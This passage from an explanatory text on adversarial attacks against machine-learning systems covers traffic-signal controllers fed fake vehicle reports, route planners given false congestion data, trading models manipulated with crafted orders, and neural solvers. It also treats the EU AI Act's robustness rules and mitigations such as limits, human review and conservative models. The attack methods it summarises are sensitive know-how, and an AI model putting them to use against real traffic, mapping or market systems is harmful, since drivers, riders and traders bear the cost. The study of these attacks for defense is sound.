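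Limiting what each decision can do reduces the damage when an attack succeeds. A fooled spam filter does less harm if it moves messages to a folder than if it deletes them. A bank can let its fraud classifier approve small payments and require a second confirmation for large ones. If a fooled classifier can release at most £200 at a time instead of £20,000, the attacker needs 100 successes to steal the same amount, and a daily limit on the account can stop them before then. These measures don't depend on a norm or a perturbation budget.

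Sending uncertain cases to a person can take a lot of staff. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. At 50,000 images a day, people would have to check 6,000, 2,000 or 500 images, and each reduction takes ten times as much computing. An attacker can also overwhelm the reviewers by crafting images that force the classifier to abstain.

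If a system sends only its uncertain cases to human reviewers, they won't see its confident mistakes. Crafted inputs often produce such mistakes, as the handwritten digits altered with FGSM did. A business can catch some of these mistakes by also having people check a random sample of confident decisions, though a small sample will seldom include a rare attack.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law requires this combination of measures in general terms. Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their working life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The article gives backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. It also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks, including poisoned training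 data and adversarial examples.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no perturbation budget, norm or minimum robust accuracy. A provider therefore can't meet it by citing a leaderboard ranking, and has to justify its measures by the risks of the particular use. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. Cars fall under separate vehicle-approval rules, so Article 15 doesn't apply directly to a car's road-sign classifier.

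These duties do not yet apply, because amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

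## Planners and design systems misled by false data or false scores

An optimiser can search perfectly and still choose badly if an attacker gives it false values. A route planner, for example, can be made to avoid a traffic jam that doesn't exist. An optimiser can also choose badly without an attacker when it looks for the highest score from a model trained on data. The model overrates some options by mistake, and a thorough search tends to find them.

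### How much a false report costs

Suppose road A takes 20 minutes and road B takes 25. A false report puts A at 30 minutes, so the planner chooses B and the driver loses 5 minutes. This loss is the planner's regret, which measures how much worse the chosen option actually is than the best one available.

If the false report adds less than 5 minutes to A, A still looks faster and the regret is zero. If it adds more than 5, the regret is 5 minutes, whether the report puts A at 26 minutes or at three hours. To cause a bigger loss, the attacker has to make a worse road look good. For example, reporting a 60-minute road as taking 10 minutes would make the trip 40 minutes longer than taking A.

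If every reported time is within e minutes of the truth, the regret can't exceed 2e. The chosen road's true time is at most e above its reported time. That reported time is no higher than the best road's reported time, which is at most e above the best road's true time. For example, if A takes 20 minutes but is overstated by 3, and B takes 25 but is understated by 3, the reports are 23 and 22, so the planner chooses B and loses 5 minutes, within the limit of 6. A planner could limit the damage by restricting how far unverified reports can move its estimates, but it would then respond too little to real jams.

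The loss can be larger when many drivers use the same planner. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, model traffic with a standard formula:

travel time = f · (1 + b · (n / c)^p)

Here f is the travel time on an empty road, n is the number of vehicles, c is the road's capacity, and b and p set how quickly travel time rises with traffic. Suppose road B takes 25 minutes when it is almost empty, with b = 0.15 and p = 4. If drivers avoiding the false jam on A fill B to twice its capacity, they cause a real jam there, and B takes 85 minutes.

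The model also allows for drivers who don't follow the app exactly. The chance of choosing a road is proportional to e^(−θ × time), where a larger θ means that drivers follow the reported times more closely. With θ = 0.2, about 73% of drivers choose A when the reports are true. A false report that adds 3 minutes to A's time lowers this to 60%, even though it doesn't change the planner's recommendation.

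Eghtesad and colleagues used this model to train a detector in simulation. The attacker tries to maximise total travel time, while the detector monitors the reported times and is penalised for each false alarm. Each side repeatedly learns the best response it can find to a mixture of the other's earlier strategies. They report that the resulting detector did much better than simpler ones. The model assumes that one correct alarm ends the attack permanently, which favours the defender, but it also lets the attacker see every vehicle's location.

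### Two stunts on working services

In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a cart of 99 smartphones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed traffic jams on the streets he walked along. Android Authority reports that each phone had its own SIM card and was using Maps for navigation. The jam appeared only while the cart was moving. If a car drove past at normal speed, Maps showed normal traffic again, so the trick worked only on an otherwise empty street.

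Digital Trends reported that Maps sent drivers to other streets to avoid the false jam, but did not say how many were diverted or how much time they lost. Google responded with a joke about cars, carts and camels, and said it loved seeing creative uses of Maps. Weckert later told Android Authority that developers worry about encryption, while something far simpler can often defeat the technology.

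A stunt in San Francisco used false demand instead of false traffic. *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025) dates it to July 2025, three months before software engineer Riley Walz announced that he was behind it. At dusk, 50 people went to a dead-end street and ordered driverless Waymo taxis at the same time. None of them took the ride, and Waymo charged each a $5 no-show fee, according to SFist (2025). Fortune (2026) reports that the pile-up led Waymo to disable rides until the next morning, and Bedigan says the shutdown covered the immediate area. Much of the detail comes from Walz's own posts.

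Like the activists who put traffic cones on robotaxis, Walz's group didn't need to know anything about the software. A dispatcher should send cars to people who order them, and a burst of orders from one street could equally come from a crowd leaving a concert. Limiting how many cars may enter a dead-end street at once would reduce the damage without requiring the dispatcher to tell such a group from a concert crowd, but some honest customers would wait longer.

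### Simulated attacks on traffic signals

Some traffic signals choose which direction gets a green light based on current traffic. Researchers have trained controllers for these signals by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the resulting rewards. If a controller counts vehicles using the radio messages they send, an attacker can send fake messages that make it count vehicles that don't exist.

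*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) tested this in a simulation of one junction in Cologne. Every 10 seconds, the controller received the queue length and the waiting time of the first vehicle in each of eight lanes, and chose one of eight signal settings. The attacker could only add fake vehicles to the two lanes on one approach. In the main attack, she used what she could see on that approach to train a copy of the controller, then used PGD on the copy to compute false reports. The table compares this with attacks that need no copy.

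| False reports | Average wait, up to 10 fake vehicles per lane | Average wait, up to 20 fake vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Random numbers of vehicles | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Computed on the copy | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

Always reporting the maximum was at least as damaging as the computed attack. The attacker can only add vehicles, so she already knows which way to change the report. Knowing the controller's weights hardly helped. In a separate comparison with 10 fake vehicles per lane, the average wait was 17.0 seconds with the real controller's gradients and 16.4 with the copy's. The average wait reached 56.4 seconds only in an unrealistic test that let her change every report in either direction.

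The attack worked by giving the attacker's approach to the intersection too much green time. With 10 fake vehicles per lane, its share of green time rose from 46% to 66%. The average wait on the other three approaches rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the attacker's own approach fell only from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds.

Saleh and colleagues also attacked five separately trained controllers, and the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, a smaller rise than for the controller in the table. Under every realistic attack they tried, the learned controller still gave shorter average waits than a signal with fixed timings, which averaged 38.9 seconds with no attack. The study covers only one junction. A single vehicle would need several false identities, or control of the device that reports the queue, to add so many vehicles.

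Drivers gained much more in an earlier simulation of 30 signal-controlled junctions in Monaco. Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, let 30 of 493 vehicles each claim to be up to ten vehicles. When the 30 learned to coordinate their claims, their average wait fell from 15.3 seconds to 1.2, while the other vehicles' average rose from 25.3 to 40.9. When they claimed to be ten vehicles every time, their wait fell to 2.0 seconds, so coordination added little. The average gain per vehicle shrank as more vehicles joined the group.

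Qu and colleagues recommend strictly checking vehicles' identities, so that one car can't pose as ten. They also suggest updating the controller often, because the colluding vehicles needed about 1,000 rounds of training, which could take at least a year on real roads. Frequent updates would do little against drivers who always claim to be ten vehicles, since that strategy needs no training. Saleh and colleagues suggest checking reports against physical limits, such as how fast a queue can grow, but did not test this.

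### Simulated orders on a stock exchange

Trading programs often predict a share's price from the order book, the exchange's public list of offers to buy and sell. Anyone can change this list by placing an order, even one that never leads to a trade. Suppose the book contains offers to buy 100 shares at $9.00 and to sell 100 at $9.02. The average price, weighted by the number of shares, is $9.01. If someone offers to sell another 200 shares at $9.02, the average rises to $9.015 although nobody has bought anything.

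Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, trained models on one minute of this average to predict whether it would rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later. They simulated the attacks by inserting the attacker's orders into Nasdaq records from 2019, so other traders could not react.

One neural network predicted Ford's stock price movements correctly 36.6% of the time. Random orders worth more than $2 million lowered its accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Orders computed from the network's gradient lowered it by 29.3 points and needed about $24,000 of capital on average. The attacker rarely had to spend much of that capital, because few of the orders led to trades. But the attacker knew the network's weights and could see the whole minute of data, including what happened after each order.

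Goldblum and colleagues also tested fixed sequences of orders, computed in advance on other data to push predictions in a chosen direction. A sequence made for the first network changed 40.5% of the eligible correct predictions of a second network with a different design. The second network had seemed harder to fool with attacks computed from its own gradients, probably because it masked them.

The models were only slightly better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The researchers did not test professional trading systems or measure an attacker's profit. Some of the computed orders resembled spoofing, in which traders place orders to create a false impression of supply or demand, often intending to cancel them. Spoofing has been illegal in the United States since 2010. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) also reports that crafted orders could harm some traders in a simplified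 simulated market.

### Learned solvers tested on problems with known answers

Some planning problems are so hard that researchers train neural networks to estimate the answer instead of calculating it exactly. To test such a network, they need altered problems whose correct answers they know. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer and colleagues, 2021) presents ways to alter logic and routing problems while keeping track of the answer.

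The logic problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values can make a statement true. An example is:

(v₁ or v₂ or not v₃) and (v₁ or v₃)

Setting v₁ to true satisfies both brackets, so a tester can add or remove terms and the statement will still have a solution as long as v₁ stays in each bracket. If a statement has no solution, removing terms can't create one, provided that no bracket becomes empty. The tester therefore knows that these changes leave the right answer unchanged, whereas researchers who make small changes to photographs have to assume it.

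Geisler and colleagues attacked NeuroSAT, a neural network that predicts whether a Boolean satisfiability problem has a solution. Changing 0.2% of the terms made it classify more than half of the solvable problems as unsolvable, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Further training on altered problems raised its accuracy under attack only from 50.0% to 54.0%, and its accuracy on ordinary problems from 89.1% to 89.6%.

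The routing problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. Suppose the shortest trip is 100 km long and includes a stretch from P to Q. A tester adds a new point Z. Going from P to Q through Z adds

distance(P, Z) + distance(Z, Q) − distance(P, Q)

If these distances are 3, 4 and 5 km, the detour adds 2 km. If a detour to Z between any other pair of points would add more, the new shortest trip is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q. Any other trip through all the points would still be at least 100 km after removing Z. Removing Z would save more than 2 km, so the full trip must be longer than 102 km.

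Adding five points to a problem made a learned route planner's trips more than 2% longer, on average, than the shortest possible. For comparison, a simple hand-written rule produces trips about 2.3% longer than the shortest on ordinary problems. The extra distance is small even when the planner's route looks very different from the best one. A user can limit it further by also running the hand-written rule and keeping the shorter trip, since a trip's length is easy to calculate. NeuroSAT's answer that a problem has no solution is harder to check because it comes without a proof.

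Geisler and colleagues used the networks' weights to compute their changes, so they measured the worst cases, not the risk from an outsider without access to those weights. Their results show that a network can be highly accurate on problems from one generator and still fail on very similar ones.

### When a search finds the model's errors

An optimiser can receive a false score even without an attacker. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 designs, each with a true value of 0, and a model that predicts their values with random errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the engineer picks the design with the highest predicted value, that prediction will typically be about 3.2, even though the design's true value is 0.

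The bias comes from picking the highest of many predictions, even though the model doesn't favour any particular design, and it grows with the number of designs searched. The highest prediction would be about 1.5 with 10 designs and about 4.9 with a million. If the engineer also had a tested design known to be worth 1, she would reject it for one predicted at 3.2, and her regret would be 1.

Searching is still useful when the designs' true values differ. If those values, like the errors, follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the winner has a predicted value of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3 on average. That is far better than a random design but only half the prediction.

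A search that follows the model's gradient can do worse because it moves towards designs unlike any in the training data, where the model's errors may be much larger. Attackers use the same calculation to fool classifiers, but here the user runs it on her own model without intending an attack.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues measured this on seven design tasks in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021). Each method received a fixed set of past designs with their scores and could not test new ones during the search. The table shows the true scores of the best designs each method proposed. In the last column, the search used the average prediction of several models.

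| Task | Best design in the data | Gradient search, one model | Gradient search, average of several models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a walking robot (Ant) | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.445 |
| Shape of a walking robot (D'Kitty) | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.892 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.000 | 1.035 | 1.586 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.499 |
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
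| DNA that binds to a protein | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.986 |
| DNA that affects protein production | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.693 |

For both robot shapes, searching with one model produced worse designs than the data already contained. The same search worked well on the biological tasks, so a learned score is not always misleading.

Averaging helps because separate models make partly different errors. If four models had independent errors, the error in their average would have half the standard deviation, and the highest prediction among the 1,000 worthless designs would be about 1.6 instead of 3.2. Models trained on the same data share many errors, so the real improvement is usually smaller. Averaging raised the score for the Ant robot from 0.293 to 0.445, which was still below the score of the best design in the data.

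### Training the model to be cautious

Trabucco and colleagues' own method teaches the model to give low scores to the designs that a search would wrongly favour. They call the result a conservative objective model (COM). Each training step works as follows:

1. Take some past designs with known scores.
2. Starting from each, follow the model's gradient for 50 steps to find a design that it rates highly.
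3. Adjust the model to lower its predictions for these new designs, raise its predictions for the past designs, and keep the latter close to their known scores.

The training loss is

½ · average squared error on past designs + α · (average prediction for new designs − average prediction for past designs)

where α sets how cautious the model is. If α is too small, the model still overrates unfamiliar designs. If it is too large, the search never moves away from the data. The method resembles adversarial training, but the trainer doesn't know the correct scores of the new designs, so it lowers their predictions without checking whether they are really bad. The final search also takes 50 steps, which keeps it within the region where training has made the model cautious.

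On a scale that makes the seven tasks comparable, COMs scored 0.985 on average, compared with 0.750 for searching one ordinary model and 0.852 for searching the average of several models. Of the ten methods, only COMs improved on the best past design in every task. On the DNA-binding task it scored 0.945, slightly below the 0.977 from searching one ordinary model, but repeated trials varied by about as much as this difference.

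Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the model does not on average overrate the designs that the search reaches, though it may still overrate individual designs. The proof assumes, among other things, that the true score changes smoothly as the design changes.

The measured improvements also have two limits. For the superconductor, the fluorescent protein and one of the DNA tasks, the "true" score came from another learned model, so a design could score well because of that model's errors rather than because it was good. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the scores given here are for the best of them. An engineer who could build only one of the 128 would have to choose it without knowing the true scores, and should expect a worse result.
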